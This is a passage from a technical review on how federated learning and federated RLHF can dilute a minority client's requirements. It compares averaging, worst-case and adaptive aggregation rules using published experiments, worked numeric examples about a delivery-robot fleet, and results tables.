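In *Federated Learning in the Wild*, Doriguzzi-Corin, Cretti and colleagues (2025) trained a shared model to detect denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic until it stops responding. Each of the 15 clients had roughly equal amounts of harmless traffic and one kind of attack that no other client had. The smallest client trained on 323 examples and the largest on about 1.48 million. The researchers chose this split as a worst case, so the results show how large the gaps can get but not how common they are.

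They scored the shared model on each client's own test data with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. The table gives the results for six training methods, averaged over ten runs. (A seventh, designed for personalised models, did far worse.)

| Method | Mean of the 15 clients | Lowest client | Clients at 0.9 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
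| FedAvg | 0.889 | 0.56 | 11 |
| FedProx | 0.856 | 0.02 | 9 |
| SCAFFOLD | 0.871 | 0.54 | 10 |
| FedSBS | 0.877 | 0.07 | 12 |
| DAFL | 0.904 | 0.66 | 11 |
| FLAD | 0.978 | 0.95 | 15 |

Whether FedAvg or FedSBS looks better depends on how the results are summarised. FedSBS favours clients predicted to improve the model most. One more client reached 0.9 with FedSBS than with FedAvg, but the worst-served client scored only 0.07, compared with 0.56 with FedAvg.

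Three clients did badly under FedAvg. Two of them were the smallest in the federation, with 323 and 646 training examples, and they scored 0.78 and 0.61. If all the clients took part in a round, the smallest client's model would have less than 0.01% of the weight in the average. That client would also take seven local steps, compared with almost 30,000 for the largest.

Yet the client with the lowest score, 0.56, had about 161,000 examples, more than nine of the other clients had. Another client of almost the same size scored 0.99. Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues point out that the low scorer's attack uses the TCP network protocol, while most of the others use UDP. But the largest client's attack also uses TCP, and that client scored 1.00. Most of the small clients with UDP attacks did fairly well, including one with only 1,296 examples that scored 0.88, though the one with 646 examples scored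 0.61. So having a very large dataset, or data similar to that of many other clients, seems to help, but similarity does not always protect a very small client.

For these three attacks, the loss occurs when the models are averaged. The clients' own copies of the model worked well at the end of local training, but the averaged model did much worse. This fits the definition of dilution, with detection accuracy as the requirement. SCAFFOLD, which corrects for client drift, did not help, with scores of 0.62, 0.54 and 0.57 for the same three clients. This is unsurprising, because SCAFFOLD still weights clients by the size of their datasets.

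FLAD, the method that did best, gives more training to the clients that the shared model serves badly. In each round, every client tests the shared model on its own data and reports the accuracy. Clients with good results skip the round, and the rest train longer if their results are worse. The server then averages the new copies without weighting them by dataset size. The client that scored 0.56 under FedAvg trained in 89% of rounds and ended at 0.97, while two of the easily served clients trained in fewer than 1%. The largest clients' scores fell by at most 0.02. Network traffic doubled, but local training took much less time, partly because some of the large clients rarely trained.

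The comparison calls for some caution because Doriguzzi-Corin is also one of FLAD's inventors, and the other methods had to stop after however many rounds FLAD needed. Still, FLAD's result shows that a single model can serve all 15 clients, so FedAvg's low scores came from how it trained the model, not from the need to share one. The delivery robots' problem is harder because no speed setting suits both the school robot and the other nine, whereas learning to detect one attack needn't make a model worse at detecting another.

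### Group fairness and bias propagation

Earlier work examined whether one client's bias spreads to the others. Chang (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, summarises experiments with Reza Shokri on US census data, which divide naturally among clients. They measured the fairness gap, the difference in how a model treats two demographic groups, on each client's own data. They compared models that each client trained alone with one from federated learning and one trained centrally on everyone's data.

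Central training tended to improve both accuracy and fairness. Federated learning often did not improve fairness, and its models had notably larger fairness gaps than the central ones. Joining usually helped clients that started with a lot of bias and hurt those that started with little. In the first section's terms, some of the harm to the less biased clients came from the federated training itself, since a central model trained on the same data was fairer.

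Chang and Shokri traced this harm to the averaging step. Training made a less biased client's copy of the model fairer and a more biased client's copy less fair. Averaging then cancelled the improvement and partly repaired the damage. Biased clients also strengthened particular parameters that detect a person's sex or race, and averaging passed these on to everyone. A few such clients were enough to make the shared model clearly less fair, so the size of the group did not determine the outcome, as with the unaligned clients in federated instruction tuning.

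The main results concern models that receive sex or race directly as an input. Corbucci, Heilmann and Cerrato (2025), in *Benefits of the Federation?*, left those inputs out and asked what happens when clients want different kinds of fairness. Their clients were 20 US states, each with up to 20,000 training records, and the task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In ten states the data were biased mainly by sex, and in the other ten mainly by marital status. Some of this bias was already in the data, and the researchers created or strengthened the rest by removing records.

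They measured demographic disparity, the difference between two groups in the chance of receiving a given prediction. Each federation tried to reduce disparity for one attribute, using one of three methods:

- FedMinMax minimises the loss of the demographic group that the model serves worst.
- PUFFLE adds a penalty for disparity to each client's loss.
- Reweighing gives more weight to combinations of group and outcome that are rarer than they should be. Suppose a client has records of 50 men and 50 women, 40 of the 100 people earn over $50,000, and only 10 of those 40 are women. If sex and income were unrelated, there would be 20 such women, so each of the 10 counts double.

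When the federation corrected for one attribute and a client's main disparity was on the other, the client's disparity often ended up worse than if it had trained alone with no correction. Most clients also reduced disparity more by training a fair model on their own data than by joining a federation, although joining improved accuracy for more of them. A few states, such as Vermont, gained from joining under most methods.

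The two aims did not always conflict. Federations that worked on marital status often reduced disparity by sex more than federations that worked on sex. Corbucci and colleagues suspect that this depends on how the two attributes are related in the data, but they did not test the idea. Splitting the clients into two federations by aim reduced disparity for both attributes, at a slight cost in accuracy. Clients must then know their own bias and reveal it to whoever forms the groups. (A later section considers separate models in general.)

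Ten states had one aim and ten had the other, so neither group was a minority. The neglected clients lost out because the federation had adopted the other group's goal, not because they were outnumbered.

### Giving the worst-off client more weight

If the trouble is that FedAvg minimises an average, a designer can change what the system minimises. Mehryar Mohri, Gary Sivek and Ananda Theertha Suresh proposed the most direct change in 2019, under the name agnostic federated learning (AFL). It looks for the model w that minimises the largest loss of any client:

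minimise over w: max(F₁(w), F₂(w), …, F_K(w))

where F_k is client k's loss. In practice the server gives the clients weights that add up to one and shifts weight towards those with the highest loss, while the clients keep training on the reweighted sum.

Tian Li and colleagues published a milder version in the same year, called q-fair federated learning (q-FFL). It minimises

p₁F₁(w)^(q+1)/(q+1) + … + p_K F_K(w)^(q+1)/(q+1)

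where p_k is client k's ordinary weight and q is a number that the designer chooses. Each client's gradient then counts p_k · F_k^q, so at q = 1 a client with twice the loss gets twice the weight, and at q = 5 it gets 32 times the weight. Setting q to 0 gives FedAvg's objective, and as q grows the result approaches AFL's.

For the ten robots, the outcome depends on h, the curvature of the tenth robot's loss. As before, that loss is hθ²/2, and the other nine robots each have the loss (θ − 1)²/2. The table gives the speed that each objective selects, with equal ordinary weights and without the shift that local steps cause. The school's limit is 0.2.

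| Curvature h of the tenth robot's loss | Average loss | q-FFL, q = 1 | q-FFL, q = 5 | Largest loss (AFL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 25 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

With AFL, the tenth operator needs a curvature of at least 16 to keep the fleet within the limit, instead of 36 with the average loss. AFL also has an advantage for a small minority in a growing federation, because the speed it gives depends only on the largest loss and stays the same however many fast robots join. With 99 fast robots and a curvature of 91, the average loss gives a speed of 0.52, q-FFL with q = 1 gives 0.19, and AFL still gives 0.09.

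AFL still does not enforce a limit. When the curvature is 1, it settles at 0.5, where all ten robots have the same loss and the fleet drives at more than twice the permitted speed. The tenth robot's weight in AFL resembles the multiplier from an earlier section, which rises until the limit holds, but the weight stops rising once the tenth robot's loss is no higher than the others'.

AFL also compares losses between clients, so each operator's choice of units affects the result. If the tenth operator multiplies its loss by four, raising the curvature from 9 to 36, AFL's speed falls from 0.25 to 0.14, although nothing about the school has changed.

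### What the reweighting costs

*Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (Carey and Wu, 2025) compared these objectives on two image-recognition tasks with five clients each. The clients had different shares of unclear images, which were digits that even a person might misread in one task and traffic signs with lens glare in the other. The table gives percentage accuracy for the clients with the noisiest and cleanest data, each on its own test data, and for the shared model on a separate set of clear images.

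| Method | Digits: noisiest client | Digits: cleanest client | Digits: clear images | Signs: noisiest client | Signs: cleanest client | Signs: clear images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 91.0 | 96.4 | – | 89.4 | 98.1 | – |
| FedAvg | 87.3 | 96.0 | 93.8 | 93.6 | 97.1 | 97.7 |
| q-FFL, q = 0.1 | 88.4 | 94.6 | 93.3 | 97.1 | 98.1 | 98.4 |
| q-FFL, q = 5 | 85.8 | 90.7 | 91.3 | 86.9 | 77.2 | 87.1 |
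| AFL | 91.2 | 91.3 | 91.0 | 95.7 | 95.0 | 97.0 |

On the digits, the noisiest client lost almost four points by joining FedAvg instead of training alone. AFL restored those points, but the cleanest client lost almost five and performance on clear images fell by about three. On the traffic signs, the noisiest client gained by joining FedAvg, and AFL added another two points. So a client with unusual data isn't always worse off for joining.

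A high q did badly in both tasks. At q = 5, every client, including the noisiest, did worse than under FedAvg. One possible reason is that heavy weighting makes training unstable or slow. Another is that noisy data have a high loss under any model, so the extra weight goes to errors that training can't remove.

Small differences in this table are not very reliable. With q set to exactly 0, q-FFL has the same kind of objective as FedAvg, but in Carey and Wu's tests the noisiest traffic-sign client scored 98.1% with q-FFL and 93.6% with FedAvg. Implementation details evidently mattered as much as the objective did.

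Carey and Wu's own method, UDJ-FL, gives extra weight to clients with noisy data instead of to clients with a high loss. On the digits, a mild form raised the noisiest client's accuracy to 90.1%, with 92.4% on clear images, which is a better compromise than AFL's. Carey and Wu also measure fairness to the worst-off client by taking its change in accuracy relative to FedAvg and subtracting the average change of the others, but this score can mislead. On the traffic signs, a stronger form of UDJ-FL got the best score of all the methods, 8.3, even though the noisiest client's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 87.5%. The score was high only because the others fell by about 14 points on average. No form of this weighting would help the school robot, whose data may be clean.

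AFL can cause a further problem when several clients are doing badly. Cui, Pan and colleagues, in *Addressing Algorithmic Disparity and Performance Inconsistency in Federated Learning*, warn that concentrating on the single worst client can make another one worse. Their method, FCFL, uses a smoothed version of the largest loss that takes all clients into account. It also lets each client state a hard limit:

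minimise the largest loss, subject to g_k(w) ≤ ε_k for every client k

Here g_k is the disparity between two demographic groups in client k's data, and ε_k is the largest disparity that client k accepts. If the robots used the same form, with the shared speed as g and 0.2 as the tenth robot's ε, AFL's choice of 0.5 would become 0.2, even with a curvature of 1. Cui and colleagues prove that their method can converge to a model that stays within every client's limit and has the smallest worst loss among such models. Of the methods in this section, this one is closest to protecting a stated limit, though the limits concern group fairness and not safety.

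### Counting the clients whose requirement is met

Cho, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues (2022), in *Maximizing Global Model Appeal in Federated Learning*, ran the closest existing test of stated requirements. Each client k sets a threshold ρ_k, the highest loss it will accept, and the researchers report the share of clients for which

f_k(w) < ρ_k

where f_k(w) is the shared model's true loss on client k's kind of data. In the experiments, each client took 100 training steps alone and used the resulting loss as its threshold. The requirement therefore meant that the shared model must beat what a client could quickly achieve by itself.

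They trained on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) with 100 clients and on handwritten characters (EMNIST) with 500. Training lasted 200 rounds. From the tenth round on, clients could leave whenever the shared model missed their threshold. MaxFL is their own method.

| Method | Clothing: clients satisfied (%) | Clothing: accuracy (%) | Characters: clients satisfied (%) | Characters: accuracy (%) |
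|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 4 | 43.7 | 2 | 35.2 |
| FedProx | 5 | 44.6 | 0.4 | 34.1 |
| SCAFFOLD | 0 | 39.9 | 0 | 34.8 |
| q-FFL | 0 | 29.9 | 0 | 16.0 |
| MaxFL | 37 | 70.9 | 25 | 57.3 |

FedAvg thus failed almost everyone, not just a minority. One reason is that the threshold was hard to beat, since a client with only a few kinds of clothing has an easier task than a shared model that must tell all ten apart. The researchers also gave 30% of the clients altered labels, so some clients' data contradicted others'. Once dissatisfied clients left, the model had less data to learn from, which probably drove out more clients.

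q-FFL satisfied nobody at all. Cho and colleagues suggest that a method which tries to do reasonably well for every client may end up good enough for none. For a preference, a small improvement for the worst-off client is worth something. For a threshold, it is worth nothing unless the client gets across.

MaxFL tries to maximise the number of clients that get across. A plain count gives training no gradient to follow, so MaxFL replaces it with the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and minimises the mean of σ(F_k(w) − ρ_k), where F_k is the loss on client k's training data. When training follows the gradient of this objective, client k's own gradient gets the weight

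σ(1 − σ)

with σ taken at F_k(w) − ρ_k. A client exactly at its threshold has σ = 0.5 and a weight of 0.25. One unit of loss above the threshold the weight is 0.20, two units above it is 0.10, and five units above it is 0.0066, about 38 times less than at the threshold. For the usual loss in classification, five units mean that the model gives the right answers about 150 times less probability than the threshold requires. The weight falls in the same way for clients that are comfortably satisfied, since they need no more help.

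MaxFL therefore disregards the client furthest from satisfaction. Cho and colleagues show this with three clients that each have a different best value for a single parameter. If the three values are close together, MaxFL chooses their average, as FedAvg would. If two are close and the third is far away, it averages only those two. Cho and colleagues present this as a strength, because FedAvg's compromise would satisfy none of the three clients.

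For the robots, suppose that each of the nine is satisfied with a speed of 0.8 or more and the tenth with a speed of 0.2 or less. Under the earlier losses, with a curvature of 91 for the tenth, the loss thresholds are 0.02 for each of the nine and 1.82 for the tenth. MaxFL's objective is lowest at a speed of 1, which satisfies the nine. The tenth robot's loss is then about 44 units above its threshold, and its weight is practically zero. The objective also has a shallower minimum at a speed of about 0.12, which satisfies only the tenth. If training averages after every small step, it ends at 0.12 when it starts below about 0.32, and at 1 when it starts above. AFL would end at 0.09 from any starting point, which also satisfies only the tenth. When only the number of satisfied clients matters, a late delivery counts as much as a danger to schoolchildren.

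The same feature protects MaxFL against clients that misreport their losses. In one test, a tenth of the clients reported falsely high losses to gain influence and sent noisy updates. MaxFL's accuracy on the clothing task barely changed, at 69.4%, while the accuracy of a rival method that gives more weight to clients reporting high losses fell from 44.4% to 17.2%. But a server can't tell from a very high loss alone whether a client is misreporting or has an unusual need. A later section discusses this problem for defences in general.

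MaxFL's advantage was much smaller on a third dataset, which sorts tweets into positive and negative. It satisfied 43% of people whose tweets were not used in training, and FedAvg satisfied 37%, a difference within the variation between runs. On the clothing task, the corresponding shares were 55% and 8%. Yet when each of these clients could choose between the shared model and its own, accuracy was 98.8% with MaxFL and 98.5% with FedAvg. Clients poorly served by the shared model lost almost nothing, because they had a good model of their own to use instead. Switching to its own model would not solve the problem for the school robot's operator if the other nine robots also drive past the school.

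### Can accuracy gaps stand in for broken safety limits?

Worst-client scores are useful evidence about how averaging might dilute a safety requirement. If a client builds its safety limit into the loss it trains on, an average that undoes the rest of its training can undo the limit too. For a network operator, detecting attacks is close to a safety requirement, and Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues observed clients losing that ability when their models were averaged.

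The lack of an accuracy gap is much weaker evidence that a safety limit has survived. In the previous section's language-model experiments, safety fell sharply while helpfulness and other abilities hardly changed. Failures on rare dangers can be just as hard to see in overall accuracy. If one case in a hundred involves the limit, a model that gets every such case wrong can still be 99% accurate.

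The reverse error is also possible. A client may lose accuracy because its data are noisy or scarce, while averaging preserves a simple limit that no participant disputes.

Even a very low score may leave the size of a safety violation unclear. The worst-served client under FedAvg had an F1 of 0.56 on test data that were about half attacks. A single model with that score could have missed anywhere from 22% to 61% of the attacks, depending on how many false alarms it raised. A model that flagged everything as an attack would miss none and score 0.67. An operator who must miss no more than 5% of attacks would therefore learn more from the number of missed attacks than from any of the scores in the first table.

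## Are minority values lost when groups align one language model?

Developers usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to teach a language model which answers people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version.

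In federated RLHF, each group of people keeps its data private. In the studies that compare groups most directly, the server's model answers a batch of questions and each group scores the answers by its own preferences. The server then combines the scores for each answer into one reward, which it uses to update the model.

These studies average rewards rather than model parameters. They train only one copy of the language model, so local training steps cannot bias the result. If a group's values are lost, the likely cause is either the rule for combining the rewards or the lack of an answer that suits everyone. The results show how a shared objective affects a minority, but not what would happen if each group trained its own copy and a server averaged the copies.

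### One reward model for everyone

Ordinary RLHF already involves a kind of average. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that a single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons learns the mixture

p = η₁p₁ + η₂p₂ + …

where p_u is the probability that a member of group u prefers the first of two answers, and η_u is that group's share of the comparisons.

Training one reward model on comparisons pooled from different groups weakens a minority's strong objections. Suppose nine-tenths of the comparisons come from people who choose a risky answer over a safe one 60% of the time, and a tenth come from people who choose the safe one 99.9% of the time. The risky answer wins 54% of all comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher.

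Averaging the two groups' rewards would give the opposite result. In the Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of such choices, the difference between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other. This difference is 0.41 in favour of the risky answer for the majority and 6.9 in favour of the safe one for the minority. The weighted mean favours the safe answer by 0.33.

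*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) cites a finding that RLHF implicitly optimises the Borda count, a voting rule that depends on how often an option beats the others. A majority vote gives a minority even less influence. In one method described in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (2024), several models each pick the answer they predict clients will prefer, and the training label goes to the answer with the most votes. A tenth of the votes can change that label only if the rest are almost evenly split.

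Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much worse a model trained on the single reward is, by group u's own standards, than the best model for that group. The bound is proportional to ε(1 − η_u), where ε measures how unusual the group's preferences are. Shrinking a group from half of the data to almost nothing therefore at most doubles its bound, and a group with ordinary preferences has a bound near zero whatever its size.

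They call this an impossibility result, but they compare the shared model with a separate ideal model for each group. Part of the gap therefore comes from sharing a model at all, and their own method cannot avoid that part either.

Their experiments show more clearly what happens to a minority. GPT-4 played the members of two groups with different tastes, and the researchers varied the groups' relative sizes. The table gives the share of each group's choices that a single reward model predicted correctly.

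| Ratio of majority to minority | Majority (%) | Minority (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8 | 70.4 |
| 2:1 | 72.8 | 48.8 |
| 6:1 | 72.4 | 45.2 |
| 10:1 | 71.6 | 42.0 |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Most of the minority's loss had already occurred at a ratio of 2:1, so a group can lose its influence without being tiny.

### Training for the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, their alternative, learns several reward models by repeatedly assigning each person to the one that best predicts their choices and retraining each on the people assigned to it. It then trains the language model to raise the reward of whichever group is worst off, much as AFL, described in the previous section, does for clients.

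GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. Across three pairs of groups, the minority's win rate was 45 or 46% with a single reward model trained on a 10:1 mix, and 56 to 60% with MaxMin-RLHF. The majority did no worse with MaxMin-RLHF. But its reward models were trained on evenly split groups. Compared with a single reward model also trained on an even split, MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's win rate by only two to eight points, and with 50 prompts, each prompt accounts for about two points.

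Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested MaxMin-RLHF with smaller minorities by repeating an experiment on film reviews in which the majority wants positive reviews and the minority wants short ones. MaxMin-RLHF approached equal treatment only when the minority made up about 20% of the population. It gives the worst-off group priority, but it has to learn what a small group wants from very few examples. The error bound is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the amount of data from the group, so a group with a hundredth of the data has a bound about ten times as large.

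Their own method learns a set of common traits from everyone's comparisons and uses each group's data only to estimate how much weight that group puts on each trait. Its win rate was up to 20% better than MaxMin-RLHF's. The method should help most when a minority cares about the same things as others but weighs them differently. If nobody else cares about a requirement, the system still has to learn it from the minority's few examples.

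The film-review groups in Chakraborty and colleagues' version were also easy to reconcile. Each group was nearly indifferent to what the other wanted, so short, positive reviews could please both. But using a single reward model trained on an 80:20 mix led to positive reviews that were too long for the minority. A minority's requirement can therefore go unmet even when the majority has no objection to it.

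A reward model can serve one group worse than another even when the groups are the same size. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated three groups of 20 raters with different tastes in writing. A single reward model agreed with one group's choices 56% of the time, but with those of the other two groups only 40 or 41% of the time. Gopinadh and colleagues call the best-served group the majority, although all three were the same size. This is weak evidence about real people, since the raters were simulated and the reward model was very simple.

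Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, also train for the worst-off group, but without a reward model. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, and they increase a group's weight as its losses accumulate. They tested the method on a small model, Gemma-2B, with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the worst-off group.

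The model served the second and fifth groups worst. If the numbers follow the paper's order of countries, these were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data. Before this stage of training, the model was already worst at identifying these two groups' preferred answers, so a lack of data was probably not the main cause. The prompt identified the group the model was answering for, so the model could give different groups different answers. A safety requirement about how the model treats everyone would not allow that. Ramesh and colleagues warn that focusing on the worst-off group may lower average performance.

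The starting model can also favour the majority. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that RLHF penalises distance from a reference model, which may already fit majority behaviour too closely. If it does, the penalty pulls the new model back towards the majority, however the rewards are combined.

### From the mean to the minimum

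A designer does not have to choose between the average and the worst-off group. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, propose a family of rules between the two, known as alpha aggregation. If N people or groups give an answer the rewards r₁ to r_N, its combined reward is

(1/α) · log[(e^(αr₁) + e^(αr₂) + … + e^(αr_N)) / N]

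where the designer chooses α. At α = 0 the rule is defined as the plain mean. As α becomes more negative, the result moves towards the minimum, and as α becomes more positive, towards the maximum.

Suppose nine groups give a risky answer a reward of 0.9 and a tenth gives it 0.1, while all ten give a safe answer 0.6. The safe answer's combined reward is 0.6 for every α. For the risky answer at α = −10, each of the nine groups contributes e^(−9), or about 0.0001, to the sum, and the tenth contributes e^(−1), or about 0.37. The mean of the ten numbers is 0.037, its logarithm is −3.3, and dividing by −10 gives a combined reward of 0.33, which comes almost entirely from the tenth group's low score.

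| α | Combined reward of the risky answer | Answer with the higher reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 0.82 | Risky |
| −1 | 0.78 | Risky |
| −10 | 0.33 | Safe |
| −100 | 0.12 | Safe |
| −∞ (minimum) | 0.10 | Safe |

The choice changes at an α of about −4, but that threshold depends on the number of groups. With 999 satisfied groups instead of nine, the risky answer scores 0.76 at α = −10 and wins again. A fixed α therefore dilutes one group's objection as the number of groups grows, and only the strict minimum avoids this completely.

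The rule also treats all groups alike, so if two groups give the same scores, an objection about safety counts as much as one about style. Because the result depends on the scale of the rewards, a group can gain influence by exaggerating its rewards (a later section discusses such abuse). Park and colleagues propose charges that make honest reporting the best strategy.

### Reweighting groups by their past scores

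Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the fixed α with a separate weight for each group, which rises if the model has served that group badly so far. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, develop the rule further and test it on more models and data. APPA works as follows:

1. Each group has a running score h, which is 0.8 times its previous value plus 0.2 times the group's average score for the latest batch of answers.
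2. The group's weight is e^((1 − h)/0.1), divided by the sum of the same quantity over all groups.
3. For each answer, the server multiplies every group's score by that group's weight, takes the exponential of each product, and uses the logarithm of their mean as the reward. If the groups' scores are already almost equal, it uses the plain average instead. The test for this is a fairness index of at least 0.99. For one answer the index is 1/(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the groups' scores divided by their mean, and the server averages it over the batch.

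Suppose nine groups have a running score of 0.9 and a tenth has 0.5. The tenth gets a weight of 0.86 and each of the others gets 0.016. If the groups give every new answer these same scores, the index is 0.98, so the server uses the weights. A change in the tenth group's score affects the reward about nine times as much as the same change in all nine other scores combined. When the tenth group's scores rise to just over 0.6, the index reaches 0.99 and the server returns to the plain average, even though the other groups are still at 0.9.

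This rule makes groups more equal, but it doesn't guarantee any of them a minimum score. It also reacts very little to rare failures, so a group that the model usually serves well gets almost no protection against an occasional answer it finds intolerable. Suppose ten groups give every answer 0.9, except that one of them gives 0 to one answer in a hundred. The index is then 0.999, so the server keeps using the plain average. The rule also gives no extra weight to a very low score on a single answer, unlike Park and colleagues' formula when α is negative.

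Limiting scores to between 0 and 1 also limits how strongly a group can object. With ten groups, one group can change the plain average by at most 0.1. If each of the other nine scores a risky answer 0.12 higher than a safe one, the risky answer wins even if the tenth scores the risky answer 0 and the safe one 1. No group can assign the penalty of −100 that let a single agent prevail in an earlier example.

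### What the two evaluations found

Both studies used 2,554 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys, on subjects such as politics, religion and technology, and treated each country as one group. APPA's tests also used OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions, with groups defined by characteristics such as party, religion and income. The model had to predict what share of people would choose each option, or rank the options by popularity. The plain average weighted every group equally, however few survey answers a group supplied.

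The 2025 study compared four rules (adaptive, minimum, average and maximum) on one small model, Gemma-2-2B. When the model predicted shares and the reward measured distance from each country's answers, the worst-served country's error was 0.07 under the maximum and 0.06 under the other three. The table gives the results for ranking, with the Borda score as the reward. That score runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for placing the popular options correctly.

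| Rule for combining rewards | Mean over countries | Worst-served country |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The adaptive rule had the best mean score, but the plain average had the best score for the worst-served country. (The paper's text gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's worst-country score, but its table lists 0.61 as the mean.) Even the maximum, which uses only the most satisfied country's score, did as well as the adaptive rule for the worst-served country. The countries' answers probably did not conflict enough for the choice of rule to matter much. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that this dataset may make it relatively easy to satisfy different groups at once.

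APPA did better in the 2026 tests, which used three small models. Each cell gives the mean score across groups, then the score of the worst-served group. Higher is better, but the tasks use different measures, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task and groups | Model | Average rule | Minimum rule | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, countries | Gemma-2-2B | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
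| Shares, countries | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| Shares, countries | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| Shares, US groups | Gemma-2-2B | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
| Shares, US groups | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.872 / 0.841 |
| Ranking, countries | Gemma-2-2B | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
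| Ranking, countries | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Ranking, countries | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| Ranking, US groups | Gemma-2-2B | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| Ranking, US groups | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| Ranking, US groups | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

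Srewa and colleagues report that APPA improves the worst-served group's score by "up to 28%" over the average rule. The 28% is the gain from 0.359 to 0.461 when Gemma ranked options for countries. But the original model had scored 0.434 for its worst-served country before any fine-tuning, so APPA's gain over that model is about 6%. Fine-tuning on the most common answer to each question had lowered the score to 0.329, and training with the average rule recovered less than a third of that loss. More importantly, the average rule left the worst-served country worse off than no training at all.

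APPA did not always give the best results. In ranking for US groups, the minimum rule was slightly better for the worst-served group with Llama and Qwen. With Gemma and Qwen, the worst-served group scored marginally higher before reward training (0.318 and 0.239) than under any of the three rules. When Qwen predicted shares for US groups, the minimum rule reached a mean of 0.823, compared with 0.780 for APPA.

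APPA also had a higher mean score than the average rule in ten of the table's eleven rows, which is odd because the average rule trains the model to raise the mean. Some of APPA's advantage probably comes from training that went better, perhaps because the reward was easier to learn from, rather than from a fairer balance between groups.

### When groups average parameters

These experiments do use parameter averaging, but in the system that scores the answers. That system relies on the researchers' PluralLLM, which predicts how a group would answer a question from a few examples of its other answers. The groups jointly train it using FedAvg, and then it stays fixed. Both the reward and the final test use its predictions as the target. If FedAvg pulled PluralLLM's predictions for an unusual group towards the majority's views, the language model could learn those views and still score highly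 for that group. The examples each group supplies should reduce this risk, but a test against the group's actual survey answers would be more convincing.

A few recent methods average the language model itself. In *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization*, Jiang (2026) analyses federated DPO, which applies FedAvg to clients' private comparisons, and examines the effects of client drift, communication frequency and differences in clients' preferences.

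Jiang and Sarkar (2026), in *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, give each client a small private set of parameters and average only the rest. They prove that training brings the gradient of the clients' mean loss close to zero, with some remaining error. As with the incongruent clients in the first section, this does not mean every client is satisfied.

The experiment tested the method on DistilGPT-2, a very small model, with five clients that each had 120 comparisons and took three local steps between averages. By the end, the model predicted between about 75% and 85% of each client's choices, up from between 30% and 60%. Ordinary federated DPO reached similar accuracy without the private parameters. Averaging therefore did not leave any client with much lower accuracy than the others. But these figures measure accuracy on the comparisons the clients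 trained on, and all five clients had the same amount of data, so the test shows little about how averaging would affect a small group.

No published test of federated preference training seems to give one small client a conflicting safety preference and report that client's results. Such a conflict is realistic. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) notes that some clients may have only helpfulness comparisons and others only harmlessness comparisons. The closest evidence is Ye and colleagues' experiment with federated instruction tuning, in which three unaligned clients out of ten greatly weakened the shared model's refusals.

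*Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) argues that a single shared language model fails to represent individual users' preferences. Some researchers instead use the average as a starting point for personalized models. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) finds that a reward model averaged across clients is a strong basis for each client's own version.

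### Are survey answers a fair substitute for safety requirements?

Surveys are useful test material because they record disagreements between actual populations, while many of the other experiments on minority preferences use simulated people. They also let researchers score each group separately. If a rule for combining rewards neglects a group even on ordinary political questions, as the average rule did when Gemma ranked options for countries, there is little reason to trust it with a safety requirement.

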